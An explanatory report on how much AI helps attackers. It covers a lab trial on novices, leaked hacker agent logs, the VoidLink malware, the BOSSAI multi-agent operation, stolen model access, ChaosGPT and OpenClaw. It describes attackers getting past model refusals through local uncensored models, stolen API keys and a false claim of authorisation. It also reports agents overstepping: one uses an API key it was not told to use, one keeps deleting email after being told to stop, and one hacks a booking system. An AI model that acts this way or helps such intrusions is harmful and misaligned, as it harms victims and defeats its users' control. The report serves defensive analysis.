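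| Actual result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

Nearly everyone failed, with or without AI. The groups differed by only one person, which could easily be chance. But with so few successes, the trial could also have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

The AI group did better on other measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner.

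Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on the three core tasks together 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6 percent, about 9 percent of novices would succeed with AI at the central estimate, and about 15 percent at the top of the range.

The participants sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, but those who used them most did no better at growing cells. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle a pipette is more useful than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

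### Bad advice and practical skill

The novices failed partly because laboratory work takes practice that no chatbot can supply, but the models also gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026).

Rodriguez and colleagues examined the DNA task, in which participants had to choose suitable pieces and a method of joining them before starting the physical work. A model could in principle do all of this planning. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as choosing correctly, but many had ordered several options and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method.

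This left only 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the physical work was as high as 41 percent, almost twice the 21 percent implied by the original count. If all 60 had started with a good plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

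Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit, so the 2025 result should not reassure anyone about current models.

The result for growing cells also suggests that practical skill is a weaker barrier than many experts had assumed. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. Producing a virus is harder because a novice has to complete several tasks in a row, and failing any of them ends the attempt.

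The trial also made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. But the participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, while a determined person could take years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory work. They expected that such a result would come with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That increase is smaller than the increase in novices' success, which suggests that the forecasters saw other obstacles besides laboratory skill, though this is only their judgement.

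Trials like this are too slow to guide most releases. The Active Site study cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial finds a danger, the company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model. It cannot do that after releasing a model's weights, so a trial of an open-weight model would have to finish before release to be of much use.

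## An amateur and an expert build attack tools with AI: the OALABS logs and VoidLink

Researchers can measure how often novices succeed in a laboratory, but they can't ask volunteers to break into real companies, so much of the evidence about what AI does for attackers comes from records that attackers exposed by mistake. Two detailed sets became public in 2026. One belonged to a beginner who left nearly everything to commercial agents, and the other to a developer who probably knew a great deal about the target systems.

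### A beginner with stolen agents

In June 2026 the security research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an analysis of a beginner's working files. According to OALABS, the beginner had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the group and was using it to attack other targets. The friend copied the files before cleaning the machine and passed them to OALABS.

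The files contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The attacker mainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and occasionally Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. He had put the agents on the server itself, so the logs were complete. They included his instructions, the tools the agents used and the reasoning the models recorded as they worked. These logs are unusually good evidence because they show which decisions he made and which he left to the agents.

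The attacker's instructions were often only a few words long, and Claude worked out the rest. It looked for services a target had exposed to the internet, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed that it had access and collected data. After each successful break-in, it wrote a report estimating the stolen data's value in dollars. OALABS concluded that Claude supplied much of the technical ability the attacker seemed to lack.

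The safeguards rarely hindered the attacker. Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, or about one for every hundred sessions. Most came when he asked how to make money from the data, and he usually got an answer eventually.

The logs document one man's break-ins at at least 14 companies. They don't show how much AI helped him, because nobody knows how many companies he would have breached without it. Unskilled attackers used ready-made hacking tools long before language models existed, but those tools don't write new code for each target, and he apparently couldn't have written it himself.

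He was much less successful after he got in. The agents eventually gave him a list of ways to profit, including extortion and selling access to other criminals, but nothing in the logs confirms that he earned any money. He also tried to steal an encrypted Bitcoin wallet but never got it open. The logs end when the server's owner found him, so he may have sold something later.

He also gave away his identity. He asked Claude to help with his résumé, which contained his full name, education and employment profile. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. An experienced criminal would have kept personal details away from the attack tools, and would not have left the tools on a stranger's server.

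He paid little or nothing for access. He used a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer and kept other stolen copies in reserve. Some other lone operators have tried to get by with local models.

### A framework that looked like a team's work

On 13 January 2026, the security company Check Point described VoidLink, a malware framework written by someone who used Chinese. A malware framework is a kit that lets attackers keep hidden control of computers they have broken into and add new functions as needed. VoidLink was designed for the Linux servers that most cloud services run on, and it had more than 30 add-ons. Check Point at first thought a coordinated team had spent months building it.

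Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) gave a very different account a week later. The developer had left a server directory open, exposing source code, test results and detailed plans that assigned the work to three teams over as many as 30 weeks. But Check Point had watched the malware develop far faster than that, and the documents looked like a language model had written them, so it concluded that the teams had probably never existed. One person had directed a coding agent in TRAE, a commercial programming tool, and the agent had written the plans and then nearly all the code.

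The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025. A week later, on 4 December, VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. To check its explanation, Check Point gave the recovered plans to a model in the same programming tool, and the model began producing code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content.

Nobody has shown that AI did 30 weeks of work in one. A model wrote the 30-week schedule, and human programmers might have needed less time. Counting lines of code also overstates how much models accomplish, because they tend to write more code than a job requires. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, estimates that the whole development took about two months and thinks a small team would have struggled to match that without AI.

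The developer probably didn't start from nothing either. Check Point found signs that the agent had received a small existing program and a description of the design. Talos found victims from as early as September 2025, two months before the first plan. It believes those victims had version 1.0 of VoidLink and that the leaked documents describe version 2.0. If so, the developer rebuilt an existing product in a week, which is still fast but is a different achievement from turning an idea into working malware in that time.

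When Check Point published its findings on VoidLink, The Hacker News reported that nobody had observed any infections outside a test environment. Talos later identified several victims, mostly technology companies and some in finance, with activity continuing into January 2026. The attackers seem to have been active since 2019, well before coding agents existed, and they apparently ran the attacks without AI. Talos could not rule out that the activity was an authorised security exercise. VoidLink records what each of its operators does, which is unusual in criminal software but useful to an organisation that has to answer to lawyers and managers.

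Whether one person made VoidLink is also less certain than headlines suggested. Check Point concluded from the leaked files that a single developer was likely. Talos found that the attackers had some of the source code, but it couldn't tell how separate they were from whoever wrote it. One person may have built the framework for a group to use.

### What the developer had to know

The security company Sysdig suspected AI involvement before Check Point published the leaked plans. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), based on the malware itself, put the probability of AI assistance at 70 to 80 percent. It attributed the repetitive parts, such as standard replies and uniformly formatted error messages, to a model. Sysdig thought a skilled developer had used AI to work faster but had supplied the security expertise and the design. The code contained precise technical notes in Chinese,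 allowed for differences between Linux versions, and included several backup routes, which suggested that the developer had experience of real attacks.

Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Elastic, another security company, obtained the source code for the part of VoidLink that hides it from a server's administrators. Some notes in the code explain steps so obvious that no experienced programmer would have bothered to explain them. Numbered rounds of corrections look like a series of requests to a chatbot. Software that works this deep inside an operating system used to take years of specialised experience to write, but Elastic believes someone with moderate knowledge of Linux could now produce it by going back and forth with an AI assistant.

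Sysdig and Elastic disagree about whether the developer could have written the code without AI. Neither company can tell from the code, because a model can write notes like an expert's as easily as notes like a tutorial's. Elastic also found ten successive versions of one feature, which may mean that the developer did not understand the problem at first, although experts also need several attempts at something unusual. The versions do show that somebody kept testing the code on real systems, recognised when it was not good enough and asked for something better. Both companies agree that a person did this part.

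Sysdig's reading seems more likely for VoidLink itself, given the earlier version and the attackers' long history. Elastic may still be right about what a less experienced person could do next time. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) credits the result to both security knowledge and disciplined management of the agent. Most users of criminal forums had neither, and asked models for malware as if they were typing into a search engine. But the discipline is ordinary project management, which a beginner can learn much faster than the inner workings of Linux.

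### What expertise still buys

Cisco Talos examined a wider range of attackers in August 2026, using AI logs and project files that the attackers had accidentally exposed online. It concluded that a person's existing skill largely determined how much they could achieve with AI. Beginners could get something to work but had trouble improving it, while experts built systems that surprised the researchers.

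One beginner wanted a tool for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. A model wrote the basic tool, but the beginner understood so little of the code that they had to go back to the model for every fault, and it increasingly refused to help.

Another operator knew a lot about sending bulk email and little about programming. An agent built him a system that could hold tens of millions of records, then spent much of its time repairing faults it had introduced. One fault prevented email providers from verifying his messages for the whole period covered by the logs, and Gmail began to restrict them. But he knew enough about email to be suspicious when a report listed all 2,050 messages in a batch as delivered, and he made the agent investigate. His expertise let him catch errors in code he couldn't have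 written. A beginner might have believed the report, just as a beginner who trains a model may not notice that it has memorised the test.

A large number of targets can make up for some lack of skill. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a French-speaking attacker from the same study who used AI to turn public information about a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and other credentials. Talos rated this person a novice-to-intermediate programmer and found mislabelled weaknesses and features that didn't work. The system scanned 9,180 computers and took data from 54, or 0.6 percent. That rate would be very poor for an attack on one chosen company, but it still gave an attacker who doesn't care which companies they hit 54 successes for very little effort.

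The most skilled people in the study used AI to find flaws that nobody had reported before. Such flaws are valuable because no fix exists yet, and the finders could disclose or sell them.

All of these people made a mistake that exposed them. Careful attackers rarely appear in such studies, so experts can probably do more than the logs show. Check Point says it learned how VoidLink was made only because of the open directory, and asks how many similar frameworks have left no such trace. Beginners who gave up before attacking anyone are probably missing too, so the beginners who do appear are probably more successful than most.

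### What separated 832 banned accounts

An AI company can also study attackers who never leaked their own files, because it has records of what they asked its models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions in all.

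Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which features of an account were associated with a high score.

The number of techniques was a poor guide. The median account used 16, which five years earlier might have suggested a well-funded and experienced group. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common:

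0.27² ≈ 0.07, or 7 percent

Technical skill predicted risk hardly any better. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself, and the remaining correlation was 0.28, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in risk.

The accounts differed more in which stage of the attack they used Claude for. Most used it to prepare, and only a few used it to move through a network they had already entered.

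| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines in a breached network | 6.5% |

The 54 accounts in the last row had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. No other technique was as good a sign of high risk. But a gap of about ten points on a 100-point scale is not enormous, and the scoring method probably creates some of it, because someone already inside a network can do more damage, and potential damage raises the score.

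The top score of 100 went to a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The campaign used 30 techniques, although several low-risk accounts used more. Its operators stood out because they had built a harness, software around Claude that let it carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide what to do next. Harnesses are easier to share than expertise, and by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that free programs reproduced much of what this group had built.

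Riskier use also became more common. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more users of low and middling skill asking for help during live attacks, though they say better detection may explain part of the increase.

Skill may still be important despite the low correlation of 0.28. The score measures how worrying an account looks to Anthropic, not how likely an attack is to succeed. An expert who asks Claude for one small piece of a devastating attack could score lower than a beginner who asks it to do everything. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably excluded people who asked a few questions and got nowhere. If most of those people were unskilled, leaving them out would make skill look less important than it is.

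### Replacing skill and replacing labour

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic makes a bolder claim, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It argues that AI has removed the advantage in labour and tools that state agencies had over individuals. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes some of the report's cases. A lone political activist attacked European parties using stolen access to AI. Two Chinese undergraduates set up agents that found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, started with one stolen credential and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

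These examples are stronger evidence that AI replaces labour than that it replaces skill. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and students who can organise a search for unknown flaws may be very good at security. The students also found only possible flaws, some of which may have been harmless. The man in the OALABS logs is a better example of an unsophisticated attacker than any of them, but his attacks were less impressive. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse.

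*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a sharp increase since September in the use of agent programs designed for security testing to attack organisations. AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, and let them attack more targets. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency judged that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker would not already have had.

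Those weaknesses were often simple. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* mentions leaked passwords, unchanged default passwords and badly configured systems. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that, in the agency's annual report for the year to August 2026, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including fraudulent emails and the misuse of valid accounts.

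Anthropic and the NCSC disagree less than they seem to, because the NCSC is describing the weaknesses that attackers exploit and Anthropic is describing the attackers. An attack that begins with a leaked password can still require many further steps that a beginner could not manage alone. Their real disagreement is over whether the tools give attackers any new ability. The tools may give none to a typical attacker, who can already do these things slowly. They gave a great deal to the man in the OALABS logs, even though everything Claude did for him was routine for a professional.

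It is unclear how long the NCSC's finding will hold, because it describes attackers who mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and both will improve. In early November the agency still expected AI to extend existing techniques more than to find new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. A month later it published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, about how progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. Some open models can already turn a published fix into a working attack, which gives beginners a way to exploit flaws that are only days old.

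For now, the weaker attackers have more trouble making money than breaking into systems. Extortion means negotiating with a victim, and selling data means finding a buyer who will pay. Even successful criminals are short of time for this. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* cites a Reuters report about an American company that contacted its attackers to give in to their demands, and the attackers asked it to wait until they had capacity. The man in the OALABS logs had at least 14 victims, and as far as the logs show, none of them paid him.

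## One operator's system of twelve agents: BOSSAI

The man in the OALABS logs left nearly everything to one or two commercial agents. In November 2026 the security company Acronis described a much more elaborate system of twelve agents, each with its own role. According to Acronis' *BOSSAI*, one person in Taiwan used it to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems.

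Acronis found the system on a server that at first looked like a badly configured development machine. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's commands and victims' data. *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records* (Reyes, 2026) adds that Acronis watched the operation for 12 days.

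### What one person coordinated

Some of the agents built and maintained the system, some scanned for weaknesses and some carried out attacks. Nine of the twelve were in use. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that the operator had connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools and could assign tasks and follow progress through two messaging apps. Saved instructions carried procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next. The operator took part of the software from free security-testing platforms.

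BOSSAI's agents did not communicate with each other, although Acronis calls the system a mesh and describes them as working together. The operator transferred all output between them by hand, copying it from one agent and pasting it into another.

He also achieved less than the hundreds of targets suggest. The agents broke into or collected data from about ten organisations in Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico. They attacked about 15 more without a confirmed break-in. In the other eight countries, they had only scanned or queued targets. In Thailand, they picked out 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities. In Mexico, they gathered about 206,800 home telephone records, but Reyes reports that these came from government statistics, postal code lists and data from the telecoms authority, so there may have been no break-in.

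The most serious confirmed harm was to emergency services. The agents took records of emergency calls in seven Taipei districts, including times and street-level locations. They also found a fire department website that exposed patient data from 2018, including heart readings and ambulance video, to any visitor. Acronis lists medical data as stolen in its summary, but in its detailed account it says only that the website exposed the data.

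The agents got into a database at a company that makes dispatch software because the company had left a default password on it. They had no confirmed success against four other emergency-service targets. In one of those cases, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist. Like the attackers the NCSC described, the operator succeeded mainly against targets with simple, unfixed weaknesses.

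### Why the attacks ran on weaker models

Commercial models helped the operator build his infrastructure but resisted when he tried to use them to find or exploit weaknesses. Chinese open models also refused, and their replies included lectures on computer crime law. Several commercial models required proof that he had permission and stopped helping when he didn't provide it.

He therefore ran the attacking agents almost entirely on local models without safety training. These models were less effective than the commercial ones, and he did not have enough computing power to run them well. He rented the chips, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*. Acronis recorded many cases of agents failing or inventing results.

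The safeguards did not prevent the attacks, but they made the operator use worse tools for some tasks. He still had good models for programming and maintenance. A commercial model may never refuse someone who only needs ordinary-looking software.

### More output than one person could check

The agents produced more material than the operator could handle. Cybernews puts the logs at about nine gigabytes. If they were plain text, at six bytes a word, they would contain 1.5 billion words. Reading at 250 words a minute, he would need:

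1,500,000,000 ÷ 250 = 6,000,000 minutes, or more than 11 years without a break

Nobody would read such logs in full, since most of the content is probably routine program output. But the logs also contained the few results worth acting on, mixed with results the agents had made up.

The operator tried to save time by giving the agents a lot of freedom and telling them not to bother him. Several of the tools ran without asking for approval. As a result, the agents made decisions he might not have made. For example, they passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it to be outside their instructions. He could have corrected them if they had asked, but answering questions from nine agents would have left him little time for anything else.

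Anthropic found a similar limit in the cases it investigated, where people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Greater autonomy lets one person attack more organisations at lower cost, but the damage at each one depends on other things.

### Whether BOSSAI had only one operator

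Acronis was highly confident that it had found a single person living in Hualien City, but could not tell what he wanted beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible. Taiwanese investigators soon gave a different account. *駭客入侵消防系統竊救護資訊 轉售殯葬業搶生意牟利*, an article on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, describes three suspects who allegedly used BOSSAI from April 2026. Two were partners with IT backgrounds, and the third belonged to another hacking group.

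The investigators believe the men broke into the dispatch systems of the National Fire Agency and the city of Taoyuan, then sold details of emergencies to funeral businesses. The businesses' staff could then arrive just after a death and approach the family before competitors. A court ordered two of the suspects detained, and the third got bail. 聯合新聞網's *駭客AI入侵消防系統竊OHCA資訊 賣殯葬業者搶生意2人羈押獲准* reports that the searches included homes in Hualien, which fits the location Acronis gave.

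No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are correct, Acronis saw only part of the operation. It had found no confirmed access to the National Fire Agency's login system, and the Taipei data it described were case records, not live information. Watching a server for 12 days may not reveal who else uses the stolen data or what happened months earlier. If the allegations hold, BOSSAI would be evidence of what two or three people can do, still far short of an organisation.

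The suspects also seem to have found customers, which the man in the OALABS logs never did, but the trade was not new. In July 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau announced the arrest of a former ambulance driver who had supplied funeral businesses with the same kind of information. According to the bureau's press release, *調查局偵破殯葬業者夥同駭客長期竊取消防局救護即時資訊案* (法務部調查局, 2025), he had done this for more than four years and expanded to 21 cities and counties, and one funeral business reached the scene before the ambulance did.

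The bureau does not mention AI, and the driver began in 2021, before chatbots could have done much of the work for him. He had also spent years on one kind of system in a trade he knew, so BOSSAI may have helped little with this particular crime. The agents appear to have widened the range of targets, since the same setup also took data from a Taiwanese lender and from universities in another country.

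Acronis sells security software, so it has a commercial reason to stress that breadth. Within days of publishing its investigation, it used BOSSAI to promote a wider report on threats to businesses. Its account of the agents' failures is more convincing than its claim that one person can now do a team's work, because the failures make the threat look smaller. Even in the press release, Acronis (2026) quotes its head of threat research making the more modest claim that AI helps "capable operators".

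### Stolen access to stronger models

BOSSAI's operator had to choose between strong models that refused him and weaker ones that nobody monitored. A person can avoid this trade-off by using a strong model under someone else's name.

In the spring of 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) did this for a month. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist used Claude entirely through stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model and bill the customer for its use. The targets were European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list.

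That is a third of the list. BOSSAI's agents reached about ten of the roughly 25 organisations they are known to have attacked, or 40 percent. Although the operator with weaker models appears to have done slightly better, the two rates don't measure the same thing. The hacktivist's list may include organisations that Claude only examined, and BOSSAI's ten include some where the agents only collected exposed data.

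The two cases differ more clearly in what happened after a break-in. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records of people's political opinions from one campaign platform, as well as party donor lists and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also found a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and used it against at least four victims. The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, so that anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name. Nothing Acronis found on the BOSSAI server seems to match this.

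Part of that difference may come from the person. The hacktivist knew how to write specialised software and had a definite political aim, whereas Acronis could find no clear plan behind BOSSAI's choice of targets. The case shows that a single skilled person can get a lot of work out of a monitored model before the company stops it.

### The trade in access

Stolen access to AI models has become a business. Thieves look for keys that companies have accidentally published in their code or apps, and sell them to brokers. The brokers supply unofficial resellers, who offer cheap access to the models and replace each key when it stops working. An attacker can sell a stolen key, or use it so that the victim pays for the computing and the activity looks like the victim's own. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

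Buyers can't be sure which model they are getting. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic passwords, which it then sold. An individual who buys access this way may get a weaker model than they paid for and lose control of their accounts.

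Attackers have used stolen keys to reach good models, but apparently not the best ones. Another criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to get into a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He or she tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. Anthropic also found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos-class models, its most capable, in the eight months the report covers.

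All of this comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude and can describe only the misuse it noticed. The company also has an interest in showing that its strongest safeguards work, though it gains little by admitting that a hacktivist used its models for a month.

### How firm the trade-off is

Other cases suggest that refusals depend a good deal on the company and the request. Trend Micro, a security company, analysed 200 conversations between a lone Russian-speaking attacker and a commercial Google agent in March and April 2026. The agent wrote and ran the software that controlled the computers he had hacked, and offered 59 improvements he had not asked for. He used the agent for a month, but the network it managed was eight computers at a dental clinic.

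| Operator | Models behind the attacks | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | Local models without safeguards | Data or access at about 10 organisations |
| Hacktivist in Anthropic's report | Claude, through stolen keys | Break-ins at 14 or more organisations |
| Man in the OALABS logs | Mainly Claude, through a stolen copy of Claude Code | Break-ins at 14 or more companies |
| Attacker in Trend Micro's study | Google's Gemini | Control of eight computers at a clinic |

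The results do not follow the strength of the models closely. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the model from that of the user's skill and aims.

*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes two more campaigns in which the operators used commercial models to help carry out their attacks. Acronis wondered whether BOSSAI's operator could have overcome the refusals with a forged letter of permission. We can't know, but SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* cites security experts who said that a model had reportedly accepted a false claim of authorisation in a separate attack that July. So neither the refusals he met nor the ease with which Claude helped the man in the OALABS logs was typical of every attacker.

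An attacker can also use a less guarded model hosted by its developer, a middle option between a closely guarded model and a weak one run at home. Forkast reports that safeguards on Claude and OpenAI's models blocked an attacker studied by the security research group Unit 42. After trying several Chinese models, the attacker chose DeepSeek and used it through the company's own servers. The attacker accepted a somewhat less capable model to avoid refusals, but did not have to rent chips or run anything locally. This access lasts only until the host notices the misuse and acts on it.

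### What better open models would change

If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in computer security, an operator like BOSSAI's will soon have local models as good as the commercial ones that refused him. GLM-5.3 already refused none of the simulated attacks in Irregular's tests. Renascence, a consultancy, reports that a company now sells a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed, so customers don't need to know how to remove them.

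Hardware would still be an obstacle, because the best open models are far too large for a home computer. But it is an obstacle that money can remove. At the earlier estimate of $72 an hour for machines that could hold Kimi K3, running it continuously for the 12 days that Acronis watched BOSSAI would cost:

12 × 24 × $72 ≈ $20,700

That is near the top of an individual builder's budget, but a person who rented the machines only for the difficult steps would pay much less. Computing may be an ordinary business expense for an attacker who earns money from the attacks.

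A better model would also need less supervision, since it would report fewer flaws that don't exist. The hacktivist already had agents check findings from different AI models before acting on them. A better model would not help with every decision, though. A stronger agent might still have passed over the Honduran base, because it would have lacked information about what the operator wanted. And if better models find more real weaknesses, the operator will have more stolen data to sort and sell.

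### What monitoring can still catch

Account monitoring works best against people who need a closed model for at least part of the job. BOSSAI's operator was one of them, even though his attacks ran locally. He asked commercial models to hack, and when they refused, he kept using commercial models to build the system. A company that connected those requests could have closed his account and perhaps warned the authorities, but it would also risk banning professional security testers.

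When an attacker uses stolen keys, the company can still see the requests, and the keys' owner may notice an unexpected bill. Anthropic banned accounts and shared its findings with other companies and governments. But the hacktivist got into 14 organisations within a month, and closing one account does little to stop someone who has more stolen keys. Faster detection would do more to limit the number of victims than to prevent such attacks.

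When an attack runs on local models, the remaining evidence is at the victim's end. Taiwanese investigators traced the BOSSAI suspects through an inquiry into a fraudulent funeral business and unusual connections to the dispatch system. Such connections had also helped expose the ambulance driver a year earlier. Neither investigation depended on knowing whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

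## Agents set loose by individuals: ChaosGPT and OpenClaw

BOSSAI's agents often acted without asking, but a person had directed them at victims and collected the results. Other people have given an agent a goal or a personality and left it to run. Such an agent might do harm because its owner asked for something terrible, or asked for something ordinary and didn't watch what it did.

### ChaosGPT

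In April 2023 an anonymous user told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The agent was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model plan its own steps and carry them out. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that it ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service.

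In the plan Futurism quotes, the agent would search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results, and then work out how to include the weapons in its long-term planning. A few searches led it to the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear weapon. It also tried to recruit other AI agents as research assistants. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

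The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* concluded that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons. Agents of that time planned badly and repeated their mistakes. Even a brilliant planner would have had trouble obtaining a nuclear bomb with ChaosGPT's search engine and Twitter account.

Models have improved so much since GPT-3.5 that this failure is poor evidence of what the same instructions would produce now. It is better evidence of what people will try, since giving Auto-GPT this goal was one of the first things anyone did with it. It would be unwise to assume nobody will give a more capable agent the same goal.

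### How OpenClaw grew

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw in November 2025 because he wanted an assistant he could text. He had earlier spent 13 years on software for displaying PDF files, which he then sold. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he recalls taking an hour to build the first version, which passed his WhatsApp messages to Claude Code and sent back the replies.

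On a trip to Marrakesh, Steinberger absent-mindedly sent the agent a voice message, although he had not built support for audio. The agent identified the file type and converted the file. Then it found an OpenAI key on his computer, used the key to get the recording transcribed, and answered him. Steinberger was delighted, but the agent had used a credential that he hadn't told it to use, which would have been less welcome if the key had belonged to somebody else.

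OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and usually sends its requests to a commercial model. It can read email, control a web browser, run commands and start tasks on a schedule. Steinberger built most of it with Codex, running four to ten agents at a time, and made at least 6,600 changes to the code in January 2026. The agent can read and rewrite the source code of the program that runs it.

Willison (2026) noted that by 15 February the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which are roughly bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. Steinberger had done most of the core work himself. He didn't have to train a model, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already done that.

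### What went wrong with the software

Steinberger put his own agent in a public chat room before he built a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a program can access. The agent's only protection was an instruction to listen only to him. He added a sandbox later, but OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, still did not turn it on by default.

Many of the early problems came from users who connected the control panel to the open internet, against the instructions in the documentation. Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), an article in a Russian computer security magazine, describes a researcher who checked several dozen reachable installations by hand. Eight had no protection, so a stranger could have read the owner's conversations and run commands. TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem* reports more than 30,000 unprotected installations, though the article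 promotes a company that sells a safer way to run the program.

The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) reports a flaw that let a malicious website take over an OpenClaw agent on a visitor's computer, even if they had set a password and followed the instructions. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours of learning about the flaw.

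Criminals also exploited the public directory of skills, add-ons with instructions for an agent on how to do a task. TechBullion mentions an audit that found 824 malicious skills, about a fifth of the directory. Steinberger arranged for an automatic check of every skill but conceded that it would not catch everything. In June 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more, including two that stole information from Macs.

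Some agents did damage without any attacker. An agent used by Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, began deleting her email and continued after she told it to stop. According to TechBullion, it had deleted weeks of correspondence by the time she shut it down. In August, an agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system and removed someone from a waiting list (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*).

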